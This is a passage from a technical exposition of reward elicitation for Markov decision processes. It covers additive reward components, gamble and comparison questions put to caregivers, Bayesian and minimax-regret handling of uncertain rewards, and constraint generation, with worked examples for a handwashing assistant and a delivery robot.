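| r_delay(d) | A small penalty for taking a long time over a step |
| r_prompt(a) | The cost of a prompt or of calling the caregiver |

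The model has 3,012 combinations of state and action, but Regan and Boutilier give the reward only 12 dimensions. They do not itemise the 12, but one possible breakdown follows from the formula. Progress and delay both depend on d, so they can be merged into one function with six values. The goal term has two values, and the prompt term has one for each of the seven actions. After fixing a zero point for each function, the designer has 5 + 1 + 6 = 12 numbers left to specify, or 11 if the unit is fixed as well. In their tests, about 60 yes-or-no questions were enough to find the optimal policy.

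The failed-prompt variable f is in the state because a failed prompt makes the next one less likely to work, but it does not appear in the reward, so the failure itself carries no penalty. The formula also gives a strong prompt the same penalty at the second step of the task as at the thirteenth, and after a long delay as after none. Two policies that reach the goal at the same times, with the same delays, and use each prompt equally often are therefore equally good, even if one saves its strong prompts for people who are stuck and the other does not.

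A caregiver might disagree, because repeating a strong prompt that has just failed may be more upsetting than giving it for the first time, apart from its lower chance of success. The designer would then have to treat the action and the failed prompt as one component. Each has seven values, which makes 49 combinations, so the penalty for prompting would need up to 48 numbers instead of 6.

### Choosing the components

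Even with additive independence, the designer must choose which variables go in each component. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) makes this choice explicit by listing the variables that each local reward function depends on as part of its definition of a factored MDP. In the server model, the designer had to decide to put demand and resources in the same component and the two servers in separate ones. Leaving a variable out of every component gives it a weight of zero, which is also a claim about the person's preferences.

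The price of a larger component grows quickly, because a function of several variables needs a value for every combination of them. With ten variables of four values each, the number of free numbers depends on the grouping as follows:

| Grouping of the ten variables | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| Ten components of one variable | 29 |
| Five components of two variables | 74 |
| Two components of five variables | 2,045 |
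| One component of ten variables | 1,048,574 |

A designer who suspects that only one pair of variables interacts can merge that pair and leave the other eight alone, which raises the count from 29 to 38. Merging is safe even if the suspicion is wrong, since a function of two variables can still be a sum of two functions. Keeping the variables separate saves 9 numbers, but fully testing whether this is justified takes 9 coin comparisons. If the person is available for only a few questions, merging a doubtful pair may be simpler than testing it.

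Sometimes a better choice of variable makes a component smaller. Suppose the three levels of demand correspond to needing one, two or three units, and the operator cares only about how many units each server lacks. This shortfall can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each server needs 4 entries instead of 12, and the two servers need 8 instead of 24. The definition of the shortfall accounts for the interaction between demand and resources, so the operator does not have to describe it in numbers.

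Variables can't always be divided into separate groups. If demand interacts with resources and resources interact with the time of day, merging all three may produce a component that is too large to specify. Generalized additive independence allows one function for demand and resources and another for resources and time. With four values per variable, the two functions have 32 entries in total, compared with 64 for a single function of all three variables. But the shared variable makes individual entries harder to interpret, because an amount that depends only on resources can be moved from one function to the other without changing the total reward.

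## The questions put to the human

Decision analysts infer local values and weights from people's choices rather than asking for them directly. They offer a person two options, often a sure outcome and a gamble, and work out which values and weights are consistent with the choice.

A reduced version of the handwashing reward, for example, has three components: the prompt, the delay on the current step, and whether the task is finished. The best prompt is silence, the worst is a call to the caregiver, and a spoken reminder falls in between. The delay ranges from none to "5 or more".

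### Questions about one component

A *standard gamble* is a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. In its local form, the sure outcome is one value of a component, the lottery is over the best and worst values of the same component, and everything else stays fixed. A caregiver could answer this version:

*For the next ten seconds, the system will either give a spoken reminder or make a draw. In the draw, it stays silent with probability p and otherwise calls you into the room. The rest of the situation, and everything that happens afterwards, is the same in every case. Which value of p would make the reminder and the draw equally good?*

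If the caregiver answers 0.8, a spoken reminder has a local value of 0.8. To see why, let λ be the weight of the prompt, v the local value of a reminder, and C the reward from the other components. The reminder is worth λv + C. The draw is worth p(λ + C) + (1 − p)C, which simplifies to pλ + C. The two are equal when v = p, whatever C and λ are. The answer is therefore the same however long the delay is, and the designer can use it before learning how much prompts matter.

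This cancellation requires only utility independence, so the reward may not be a sum even if a caregiver gives the same local answers in every situation. If components share variables, a local question must also fix the neighbouring variables at stated values, as Braziunas and Boutilier explain.

Naming an exact probability is difficult, so the designer can choose the probability and ask a yes-or-no question, called a *bound query*. For example, the designer might ask whether the caregiver would prefer the spoken reminder to a draw with a 0.75 chance of silence and a 0.25 chance of a call. A yes means that v is at least 0.75. If the caregiver then says no when the chance of silence is raised to 0.875, v lies between 0.75 and 0.875.

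Each bound query in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* concerned the reward for a single state and action. Regan and Boutilier pointed out that a designer can phrase these queries as standard gambles. With an additive reward, one answer about the spoken reminder applies to every state in which the system gives that reminder.

A *local comparison* is an even simpler question, such as whether the caregiver prefers a spoken reminder to a flashing light. Braziunas and Boutilier regard these comparisons as natural and easy to answer, but the answers only rank the options. For delay, the ranking is obvious without asking. The designer needs to know whether the fifth moment of waiting is much worse than the fourth, and must ask about a gamble or a trade-off against something else to find out.

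### Questions that set the weights

Local answers cannot show how much prompts count against delays. For that, the caregiver has to consider more than one component at a time. In a *calibration question*, the sure outcome has one component at its best and all the others at their worst:

*The person has not finished and has been stuck on this step for a long time, but the system is silent. You can accept this situation or a draw. With probability p, the draw gives you a finished task with no delay and no prompt. Otherwise the task is unfinished, the person is stuck, and the system calls you. Which value of p would make the two options equally good?*

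If the weights add up to 1, the sure outcome is worth λ, the prompt's weight, and the draw is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The human is indifferent when these values are equal, so the indifference probability is the prompt's weight.

Suppose the caregiver's answers are 0.25 for the prompt, 0.15 for the delay and 0.6 for finishing the task. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so the last question is a check. If the three answers added up to 1.3, the components might be partial substitutes, since each is worth more alone than its share of the whole. A total well below 1 would suggest complements. Inaccurate answers could also produce either result, so the total alone is not enough to identify the cause.

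Some outcomes in these questions are hard to picture, such as a finished task on which the person is still stuck. Braziunas and Boutilier let the designer start from any *reference outcome*, including a familiar one, and change one component at a time. Each weight is then a difference between two utilities, so n components require utilities for 2n outcomes, compared with n if the reference is the worst outcome.

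A familiar reference also makes the weight less precise. Suppose the caregiver's answers fix the two utilities for the prompt at 0.80 and 0.55, each to within 0.05. The weight is the difference, 0.25, to within 0.10, because the two errors can add up.

Trade-offs between sure outcomes avoid probabilities. The designer might describe a person who has been stuck for a long time just as the system is about to call the caregiver, and ask whether the caregiver would rather remove the delay or the call for the next ten seconds, again with the same future either way. If the caregiver chooses to remove the call, the prompt has at least as much weight as the delay. A follow-up question could offer to replace the call with a spoken reminder instead of removing it. If the caregiver prefers this to removing the delay, and a reminder has a local value of 0.8, the weight of the delay is at most 0.8 times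 the weight of the prompt.

Regan and Boutilier describe their 2011 heuristics for additive rewards as decision-theoretically sound. In decision analysis, a question is sound if its answer corresponds to a choice the person could face. Asking a caregiver to rate the importance of prompts from 1 to 10 is not sound, because a rating of 7 does not imply a choice between a reminder and a delay.

Sometimes a person cares about something that matches none of the model's variables. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features* (Boutilier, 2009) considers buyers who want a "safe" car, which one judges by airbags and crash ratings and another by brakes and tyres. It models this wish as a bonus for every car that fits the buyer's definition, and the system asks whether particular cars count as safe to learn that definition. A caregiver who wants the person in their care to "manage alone" might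 similarly have to say whether washing after a single reminder counts. These answers narrow down the definition, but finding the size of the bonus takes comparisons or gambles.

### Turning answers into inequalities

A planner can use these answers most easily if each one is a linear inequality, because linear programming can then search all the rewards that remain possible. But the reward multiplies unknown weights by unknown local values, so the caregiver's preference for one full situation over another gives an inequality that is not linear.

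The solution is to treat each component's contribution to the reward, rᵢ(x) = λᵢ·vᵢ(x), as the unknown. The contribution is 0 at the component's worst value and λᵢ at its best. If the answers put vᵢ(x) between l and h, multiplying through by λᵢ gives

l·λᵢ ≤ rᵢ(x) ≤ h·λᵢ

Here l and h are known numbers, so both inequalities are linear in rᵢ(x) and λᵢ even if nobody has asked about the weight yet. The other answers are linear in the same unknowns:

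| The caregiver prefers | Inequality |
|---|---|
| A spoken reminder to a draw with a 0.75 chance of silence | r(reminder) ≥ 0.75·λ(prompt) |
| A spoken reminder to a flashing light | r(reminder) ≥ r(light) |
| Removing a call to removing a long delay | λ(prompt) ≥ λ(delay) |
| Silence with all else at its worst to a draw with a 0.2 chance of everything at its best | λ(prompt) ≥ 0.2 |
| Situation x to situation y | Σ rᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σ rᵢ(yᵢ) |

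The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function whose weights add up to 1 and satisfy all the inequalities so far. This set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each new answer either cuts off a piece of it or leaves it unchanged.

Storing only an upper and a lower limit for each unknown discards information. Suppose that the weight of the prompt is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the local value of a reminder is between 0.75 and 0.875. The contribution of a reminder is then between 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and 0.875 × 0.4 = 0.35. Separate limits on the weight and the contribution would allow a weight of 0.4 with a contribution of 0.15. The caregiver's local answer has already ruled this out, because with a weight of 0.4 the contribution must be at least 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30.

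### Comparing whole courses of events

The questions so far ask the caregiver to imagine ten seconds that have no effect on the future. Anyone who fails to do so will report long-run value instead of reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation* therefore also considers comparisons between policies, between trajectories (particular courses of events), and between counts of the events that earn or lose reward. These comparisons include the future in what the person judges, so the person does not have to ignore it.

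Event counts are the simplest of these to put into words. A designer might ask:

*Over ten handwashing sessions, system A would give 12 spoken reminders and call you once. System B would give 4 spoken reminders and call you three times. The person would finish equally often and equally quickly with either system. Which would you choose?*

A caregiver who chooses A accepts eight more reminders in exchange for two fewer calls, so a call must be at least four times as bad as a reminder, compared with silence. On the local scale, a call is 1 below silence and a reminder is 1 − v below it, so 1 − v is at most 1/4 and v is at least 0.75. The bound query with a 3/4 chance of silence led to the same inequality, but this time the caregiver only had to compare numbers of reminders and calls.

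The counts must reflect how the planner discounts later events. With a discount factor of 0.9, a call ten steps from now has about 35% of the weight of a call now. Simple totals are accurate enough if discounting is very light or if the events occur at similar times under both systems. Otherwise the designer has to use discounted counts, which are harder to explain.

For whole policies, the inequality comes from the occupancies. If fᵢ(v) is the occupancy of value v of component i under the chosen policy, and gᵢ(v) is its occupancy under the rejected one, the choice implies that

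Σᵢ Σᵥ [fᵢ(v) − gᵢ(v)]·rᵢ(v) ≥ 0

The occupancies are known from the dynamics, so this is another linear inequality. In practice, a designer would describe each policy by a few of its counts, as in the question about the two systems. Zhang, Durfee and Singh show that when a robot asks its operator to choose the best of k options, it can restrict the options to policies without making the question less useful to the robot, which needs the answer only to decide which policy to follow. However, an operator may still find two policies hard to compare.

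Trajectories are more concrete, because the designer can show them on video. Each one earns a discounted sum of rewards, so a choice between two of them also gives a linear inequality. But if one clip ends with the office robot about to hand over the mail and the other with the robot in an empty hallway, the viewer may credit the first with a delivery it does not contain, again confusing reward with long-run value. To avoid this, the designer can let both clips run until the task ends or stop them in the same state.

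In Weng and Zanuttini's method, the tutor compares sequences of rewards such as "good, then bad" and "medium, then medium". With a discount factor of 0.9, preferring "good, then bad" means that

r(good) + 0.9·r(bad) ≥ 1.9·r(medium)

The possible rewards again form a polytope. The tutor can ignore the states that produced the rewards but must judge sequences of abstract levels, which may be difficult without an example of each level.

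Comparisons of trajectories have two drawbacks. First, a person may respond to a pattern that the reward cannot express. A caregiver may dislike four reminders in a row because they amount to nagging, but the planner attributes the dislike to each reminder separately. Second, each answer contains little information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient, because it tries to recover a continuous function of many dimensions from binary answers. They combine comparisons with demonstrations, though good demonstrations are hard to obtain in robotics.

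Asking for the reason behind a preference can also make each comparison more informative. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the robot also asks which feature of the reward was responsible for the person's preference, and treats the reply as further evidence about the reward's parameters. With an additive reward, if two sessions differ in delays and prompts, and the caregiver prefers the first because of its shorter delays, the designer can infer that the delay terms differ by more than the prompt terms. This gives a second linear inequality from the same pair of sessions, provided that people know the reason for their choice.

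### What people can answer

Braziunas and Boutilier cite consumer research which found that people can meaningfully compare outcomes involving no more than five or six attributes. Local questions stay well within this limit. Calibration questions can exceed it, because the lottery is over situations in which every component is at its best or its worst. With ten components, a caregiver would have to picture all ten at once.

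Questions that trade off two components at a time stay within the limit, and additive independence justifies leaving the other components out of each question. The designer still has to choose which pairs to compare. Suppose ten components form a chain, with each weight measured against the one before it, and each ratio may be wrong by a factor of up to 1.1. Over nine links, the errors can multiply to a factor of about 2.4 between the first weight and the last. If the designer instead measures the other nine weights against a single component's weight, the ratio between any two of the nine is off by at most a factor of 1.21. Both designs need nine ratios, so it is better to compare every other component with one that the person understands well.

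A more serious problem is that standard gambles give correct utilities only if people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis on elicitation in artificial intelligence, cites strong psychological evidence that people may depart from this theory systematically. It shows that the standard elicitation process can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, a rival theory in which people distort probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory has predicted risky choices better in experiments.

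Suppose, for example, a caregiver treats a stated probability of 0.9 as if it were 0.7. If a spoken reminder has a true local value of 0.7, the caregiver will be indifferent at a stated probability of 0.9, and the designer will record 0.9. Under the true value, one call is as bad as about 3.3 reminders, but under the recorded value it is as bad as 10. A planner using the recorded value would give nine reminders to avoid one call, far more than the caregiver would accept. The order of the local values would still be correct as long as the caregiver treats higher stated probabilities as higher. Comparisons of sure outcomes and event counts can be used to check the answers to the gambles.

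Boutilier lists framing, anchoring and endowment effects among the drawbacks of standard questions. A spoken reminder may seem better to a caregiver if the designer describes it as an alternative to a call rather than as an interruption of silence. The number in a bound query may also bias the answer towards that number. Boutilier adds that these questions leave people no room to explore their preferences or work them out as they answer, which matters for anyone who has never considered how many reminders are as bad as one call.

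Braziunas and Boutilier studied 40 people who used a recommendation system to look for rental accommodation. In Boutilier's summary, the users found the system's worst-case method of choosing recommendations understandable and were very satisfied with the interaction. They also reached near-optimal choices with less time and effort than by searching a small database, and found some types of question more acceptable than others. These results are encouraging, but choosing an apartment is a one-off decision among familiar options, and no one had to separate an immediate reward from its consequences.

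Boutilier also concluded that additive models were not realistic for these users, but that the procedure for eliciting more general ones soundly was "overkill". A designer may therefore have reason to use simple questions even when the additive assumption is only approximately true.

Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found that people's familiarity with an item and their opinion of it affected how much detail they were willing to give. Participants preferred to add detail by expressing feelings rather than by using a finer rating scale, and did not want to make extra effort that seemed unnecessary. A designer who asks for a probability to two decimal places should therefore expect some resistance, and can avoid it by asking only whether the probability is above or below a round number.

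The timing of a question also matters. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier observe that people often answer more easily and accurately about their present or recent circumstances than about remote ones. In their model, the effort of answering a question and the noise in the answer depend on the current state. The home's temperature therefore affects which questions are easy to answer, so controlling the heating and learning the preferences become one problem. For handwashing, this suggests asking about reminders just after a session in which the system gave several. People may also judge a component's worst values, which anchor its whole scale, least reliably, because a good system rarely lets them occur.

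### Wrong and uncertain answers

If the designer treats every answer as a strict inequality, a single mistake can permanently exclude the true reward. Suppose a spoken reminder has a local value of 0.8, but the caregiver mistakenly chooses it over a draw with a 0.875 chance of silence. The feasible set now contains only values of 0.875 and above. Later bound queries will use numbers in this range, and the caregiver will correctly say no to all of them. The system will settle on a value close to 0.875 without detecting a contradiction. In other cases, a later answer contradicts the mistake, and no reward satisfies all the inequalities.

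One remedy is to let people say that they are not sure. Regan and Boutilier handle this answer with a tolerance ε, and leave noisy answers to future work. If the caregiver cannot decide between the reminder and a draw with probability p, the two options must be nearly equal, so the designer can require that

(p − ε)·λ ≤ r(reminder) ≤ (p + ε)·λ

When ε is small, "not sure" gives more information than yes or no because it bounds the value from both sides. A designer can also interpret ordinary answers more loosely, reading a yes as "at least p − ε". This protects against mistakes in close cases but requires more questions. It does not protect against misunderstood questions, because those answers may be wrong by any amount.

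*Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* supports offering this option. When a person finds a comparison hard, forcing a choice produces noisy answers, so the robot has to ask more questions. But people can recognise which comparisons are hard for them, and the robot can learn from that too.

Bayesian methods are more tolerant of mistakes. Instead of removing rewards from consideration, they give each possible reward a probability and adjust it after every answer. This requires a *response model*, which states how likely each answer is for a person with a given reward. Suppose that the local value of a reminder is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, all equally likely at first, and that the caregiver answers bound queries correctly nine times out of ten. After a yes at 0.75 and a no at 0.85, the probabilities are:

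| Local value | At first | After yes at 0.75 | After no at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

If the designer had instead repeated the question at 0.75 and received a no, the probabilities would have returned to 0.25 each. With strict inequalities, the same two answers would have ruled out every possible value.

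A fixed error rate is a crude model because people make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal. A common alternative sets the probability of choosing the better option to 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in value between the options and β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 20, a person chooses correctly about 73 percent of the time when the difference is 0.05 and over 99 percent of the time when it is 0.25.

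The same formula shows why informative questions tend to be difficult. A bound query that splits the remaining possibilities in half is often close to the person's point of indifference, where errors are most likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that a robot that chooses questions only to minimise its own uncertainty may ask ones that are very hard to answer. It recommends choosing each question by weighing what the robot would learn from a correct answer against the person's ability to give one confidently.

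*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* models elicitation as a POMDP, which is an MDP whose state is partly hidden. The hidden part is the person's utility function, and each answer is a noisy observation of it. The system accounts for this noise when it decides whether to ask a question. Each question carries a penalty, and the system can skip a question when the penalty outweighs how much the answer could improve the decision.

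With many components, there are too many possible rewards to list in a table, and exact Bayesian calculation becomes difficult. Monte Carlo methods use random sampling instead. A system can draw several thousand sets of weights, score each one by how well it predicts the person's answers, and average over them. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) applied these methods to additive rewards in *Monte Carlo preference elicitation for learning additive reward functions*.

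Response models usually treat mistakes as random, so that they average out over many questions, but systematic distortions do not. A caregiver who always treats a probability of 0.9 as 0.7 will give the same misleading answer every time, and a Bayesian system will become increasingly certain of the wrong value. Repeating the gamble cannot reveal the problem, but asking about event counts can, because a caregiver who distorts probabilities may still count reminders and calls correctly.

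## Choosing a policy while the reward is partly unknown

After a few answers, the feasible reward set usually still contains many reward functions, which may have different best policies. The planner then faces an *imprecise-reward MDP*, in which it knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but knows only that the reward function lies in the feasible set. To act now, or to judge whether another question is worthwhile, the planner needs a rule for choosing a policy without knowing which reward function is true. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret, a criterion they credit to Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*.

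### Regret, max regret and minimax regret

Let V(π, r) be the value of policy π when the reward is r. The *regret* of π under r is the value lost by following π instead of the best policy for r:

Regret(π, r) = max over all policies π′ of [ V(π′, r) − V(π, r) ]

The *max regret* of π is its largest regret over the feasible reward set R:

MR(π) = max over r in R of Regret(π, r)

*Minimax regret* is the smallest max regret that any policy achieves:

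MMR(R) = min over π of MR(π)

These definitions describe a game against an imaginary adversary. The planner chooses a policy, and the adversary then chooses a feasible reward function and a rival policy to maximize the planner's loss. Both policies are evaluated under the same reward function, so a policy has high regret only if another policy would have done much better under that reward. If every policy does badly under a reward, that reward doesn't give any of them high regret.

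### A delivery robot with two unknown weights

Suppose that a delivery robot's reward has three yes-or-no components: whether it is on time, whether it is quiet, and whether its battery is well charged. The designer fixes the weight of punctuality at 1, which sets the unit of reward. The weight of quiet, q, and the weight of the battery, b, each lie between 0 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 there are 10 discounted steps in total, and three policies spend them as follows:

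| Policy | Steps on time | Steps quiet | Steps charged | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 + 2q + 5b |
| Quiet | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 + 9q + 5b |
| Slow | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 + 8q + 5b |

The battery contributes 5b to all three values, so b cancels out and the planner's choice depends only on q. Slow is never the best choice, because Quiet beats it by 2 + q. Fast beats Quiet by 4 − 7q, which is positive when q is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

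The difference between two policies changes at a constant rate as q changes, so each policy has its largest regret at one end of the range:

| Policy | Regret if q = 0 | Regret if q = 2 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Quiet | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Slow | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Quiet has the lowest max regret of the three, but the planner can do better by randomising. If it chooses Fast with probability p and Quiet otherwise, its expected regret is 4(1 − p) when q = 0 and 10p when q = 2. These are equal at p = 2/7, which gives a max regret of 20/7, or about 2.86. This is the minimax regret if the achievable occupancies are those of the three policies and their mixtures.

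That figure is an average over the coin toss. If the coin selects Fast and q turns out to be 2, the robot still loses 10. The planner can get the same average occupancies by randomising the action in each state instead. A designer who does not want the robot's behaviour to depend on chance can restrict the choice to the three original policies and accept a max regret of 4.

Now suppose the designer asks the user whether q is at least 1. If the answer is yes, Quiet beats Fast by at least 3 under every remaining reward, so its max regret is zero. Quiet is therefore optimal, even though q could still be anything from 1 to 2 and the designer has not asked about b. If the answer is no, q lies between 0 and 1. Fast now has a max regret of 3, and Quiet still has a max regret of 4. Choosing Fast with probability 4/7 and Quiet otherwise reduces the max regret to 12/7, or about 1.71.

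### Maximin and expected value

*Maximin* chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value. All three of the robot's policies are worth least when q = b = 0, where Fast is worth 9, Quiet 5 and Slow 3, so maximin chooses Fast. But Fast is also the policy that could be worth 10 less than the best alternative.

The Bayesian approach gives each feasible reward a probability and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. Because value is linear in the reward, the expected value of a policy equals its value under the average reward, and the planner only has to solve one ordinary MDP. If all values of q and b from 0 to 2 are equally likely, both weights average 1. Quiet is then worth 19, and Fast and Slow are worth 16 each. The three criteria lead to three different choices:

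| Criterion | Choice | Guaranteed value | Max regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Fast | 9 | 10 | 3.57 |
| Minimax regret | Fast with probability 2/7, otherwise Quiet | 6.14 | 2.86 | 1.43 |
| Expected value | Quiet | 5 | 4 | 0.57 |

Maximin needs only the feasible set and suits problems in which falling below some level would be disastrous. It is also easier to compute. Researchers often use it when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Regan and Boutilier object that it produces conservative policies because it optimizes for the worst reward, even when no policy could do well under that reward.

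Maximin also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Suppose the designer replaces the reward of q for each quiet step with a penalty of q for each noisy one. This subtracts 10q from the value of every policy, so it changes neither the ranking of the policies under any given reward nor their regrets. Fast is now worth 9 − 8q + 5b and Quiet 5 − q + 5b. Their guaranteed values are −7 and 3, so maximin switches from Fast to Quiet even though the user's preferences haven't changed.

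Maximin is also a poor measure of progress during elicitation. If the user answers that q is below 1, the worst case is still q = 0 and Fast still guarantees 9, so the guaranteed value does not reflect what the planner learned. Max regret, however, falls from 2.86 to 1.71. Even complete knowledge of the reward could not improve on the chosen policy by more than its max regret, which Regan and Boutilier give as a reason for using regret to guide elicitation.

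The expected-value approach needs a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before the user has answered any questions. A designer might base it on earlier users. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated observed behaviour as evidence about preferences and derived a probability distribution over them, which a planner could use in the same way. If the prior is accurate, no policy does better on average than the one this approach chooses, but there is no guarantee if the prior is wrong. For example, if the designer thinks q averages 0.5, the planner chooses Fast, which loses 10 if q is really 2.

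Minimax regret requires no probabilities, but it gives full weight to the extremes of the feasible set, however unlikely they are. If the designer cautiously widens the range of q to [0, 4], Fast's max regret rises from 10 to 24, and the probability of choosing Fast falls from 2/7 to 1/7. These results are the same even if the designer considers a value of 4 almost impossible.

The choice can also change when another policy becomes available, even if the planner does not use it. Suppose a fourth policy is on time for 4 steps, quiet for 10 and charged for 5. At q = 2 it beats Quiet by 1, which raises the regret of both Fast and Quiet at that value. The planner still does best by mixing Fast and Quiet, but it now chooses Fast with probability 3/14 instead of 2/7. This does not happen when the planner maximizes expected value, because a policy's expected value does not depend on which other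 policies are available.

Minimax regret and expected value both depend on the unit of reward, because both compare losses across reward functions. The robot's designer fixed the weight of punctuality at 1. Suppose the designer instead makes the weights of each reward function add up to 1. When q = 2 and b = 0, this divides every reward by 3, so Fast's regret there drops from 10 to 10/3. Quiet's regret at q = b = 0 remains 4. Fast now has a lower max regret than Quiet, and the best mixture chooses Fast with probability 6/11.

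Neither convention is a fact about the user, and asking the user about q and b cannot show which is right. But a policy with zero max regret is optimal under both, so the choice of convention stops mattering once the best policy can be identified from the user's answers.

A simpler idea is to plan for one reward in the middle of the feasible set. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the *Chebyshev centre* of a set as a point whose greatest distance to any member of the set is as small as possible. With ordinary distance between weights, the centre of the robot's feasible set is q = b = 1. The best policy for that reward is Quiet, whose max regret is 4, so planning for a central reward may not give the policy with the lowest max regret. Minimax regret also minimises a worst case, but it measures lost value instead of distance between rewards.

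### Constraint generation

When the reward is known, a linear program finds the best occupancies. When it is uncertain, the planner chooses occupancies f to minimize a number δ, subject to no rival policy beating f by more than δ under any feasible reward. This requires one constraint for every pair of feasible reward and rival policy, which is far too many to write down.

*Constraint generation* starts with a short list of rewards and adds others only when they matter. Let r·f stand for the sum of the occupancies in f, each multiplied by its reward. The *master program* is

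minimise δ, subject to

δ ≥ r·g − r·f for every pair (g, r) on the list

together with the linear equations that make f a possible set of occupancies. Each pair consists of a feasible reward r and the occupancies g of the best policy for it. The solution is the best policy against the rewards on the list. In the second step, the *adversary's subproblem*, the planner searches the whole feasible set for the reward and rival policy that give this candidate the largest regret. If the largest regret exceeds δ, the planner adds the new pair to the list and solves the master program again. Otherwise the candidate has the lowest possible max regret.

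For the delivery robot, suppose the list starts with only the reward with q = 1, for which Quiet is the best policy. The battery weight can have any value because it cancels out.

| Round | Values of q on the list | Probability of Fast | δ | Largest regret in the subproblem | Value of q to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 4/7 | 1.71 | 5.71 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 2 | 2/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | none |

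δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret in every round because it accounts for only some of the possible rewards. The largest regret in the subproblem is the candidate's true max regret. This value can rise between rounds, as it does here from 4.00 to 5.71, so a planner that runs out of time should return the candidate with the lowest max regret it has found, which may not be the latest.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* introduced this procedure for imprecise-reward MDPs as an application of Benders decomposition. The master program is a linear program. The subproblem is harder because its objective multiplies the reward by the rival policy, and both are unknown.

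Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, write out the subproblem in full. Let V(s) be the rival policy's value from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) its value if it takes action a first. The adversary maximises the rival's value from the starting state minus r·f. The value of the best policy satisfies V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a), but a linear program cannot express this equation while the reward is unknown. Requiring V(s) to be at least every Q(s,a) is not enough, because the adversary gains from a high V(s) and could inflate it without limit. The program therefore has a variable I(s,a) that equals 1 if the rival takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise, with the constraint

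V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M·(1 − I(s,a))

where M is a large constant. For the action that the rival takes, I(s,a) is 1 and V(s) can be no higher than Q(s,a). For the other actions, M makes the constraint irrelevant. A program that combines ordinary variables with 0-or-1 variables like these is a *mixed-integer program*. The office robot, with 400 states and seven actions, would need 2,800 of the 0-or-1 variables.

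### Why the problem is hard

Regan and Boutilier note that computing a policy with minimax regret is NP-hard, which Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*. A method that solved every case efficiently would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method.

The difficulty is that the adversary chooses both a reward and a rival policy. If the reward is fixed, finding the best rival is an ordinary MDP, and if the rival is fixed, finding the most damaging reward is a linear program. When both can vary, a reward can be more damaging than all the rewards near it but less damaging than one elsewhere in the feasible set, so a search that improves the reward in small steps may miss the most damaging one. Maximin avoids this problem because its adversary chooses only the reward that gives the planner's policy the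 lowest value.

Additivity can make the problem much easier. For any policy, regret is greatest at a corner of the feasible set, for the same reason that the delivery robot's regret was greatest at one end of the range of q. The planner can therefore solve an ordinary MDP at each corner, put all the resulting pairs on the list, and run the master program once. The delivery robot's feasible set is a square with 4 corners. The office robot's additive reward had five free numbers, so if each has its own lower and upper limit, there are 2⁵ = 32 corners. If all 2,800 entries of its full reward table had such limits, there would be 2²⁸⁰⁰ corners. Answers that compare several parameters at once can create new corners, so this shortcut works best with few parameters and mostly separate limits.

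### Nondominated policies

Another approach lists the adversary's possible replies in advance. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for some feasible reward. Of the delivery robot's policies, Fast and Quiet are nondominated and Slow is not. The adversary always does best with a nondominated policy, because the policy it picks must be optimal for the reward it picks. With a list of all the nondominated policies, the planner can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program per policy, each of which finds the reward that gives that policy the largest advantage over the current candidate.

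Regan and Boutilier tested this method on small random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions, in which every state and action had its own uncertain reward. The method took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer approach. Xu and Mannor had proposed putting all the nondominated policies into one large linear program, which took more than 100 seconds when there were over 1,000 policies. These times exclude finding the nondominated policies.

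To find them, Regan and Boutilier adapted Witness, an algorithm for POMDPs. Their version, πWitness, starts with the best policy for an arbitrary feasible reward. It then tests changes to this policy. In each change, the machine takes a different action in one state and then follows the policy as before. For each change, a linear program searches for a "witness", a feasible reward under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If there is one, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward to its collection and later tests changes to this new policy too. The collection is complete when no change to any policy in it has a witness.

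The running time of πWitness is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of nondominated policies, so the method is practical only if that number is manageable. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems with 64 states, 20 for each row below, it grew quickly with the reward dimension, which counts two parameters for every yes-or-no variable in the reward:

| Reward dimension | Mean number of nondominated policies | Standard deviation | Mean time to find them |
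|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 707 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered far less. The standard deviations are nearly as large as the means in most rows, so two problems of the same size can differ greatly.

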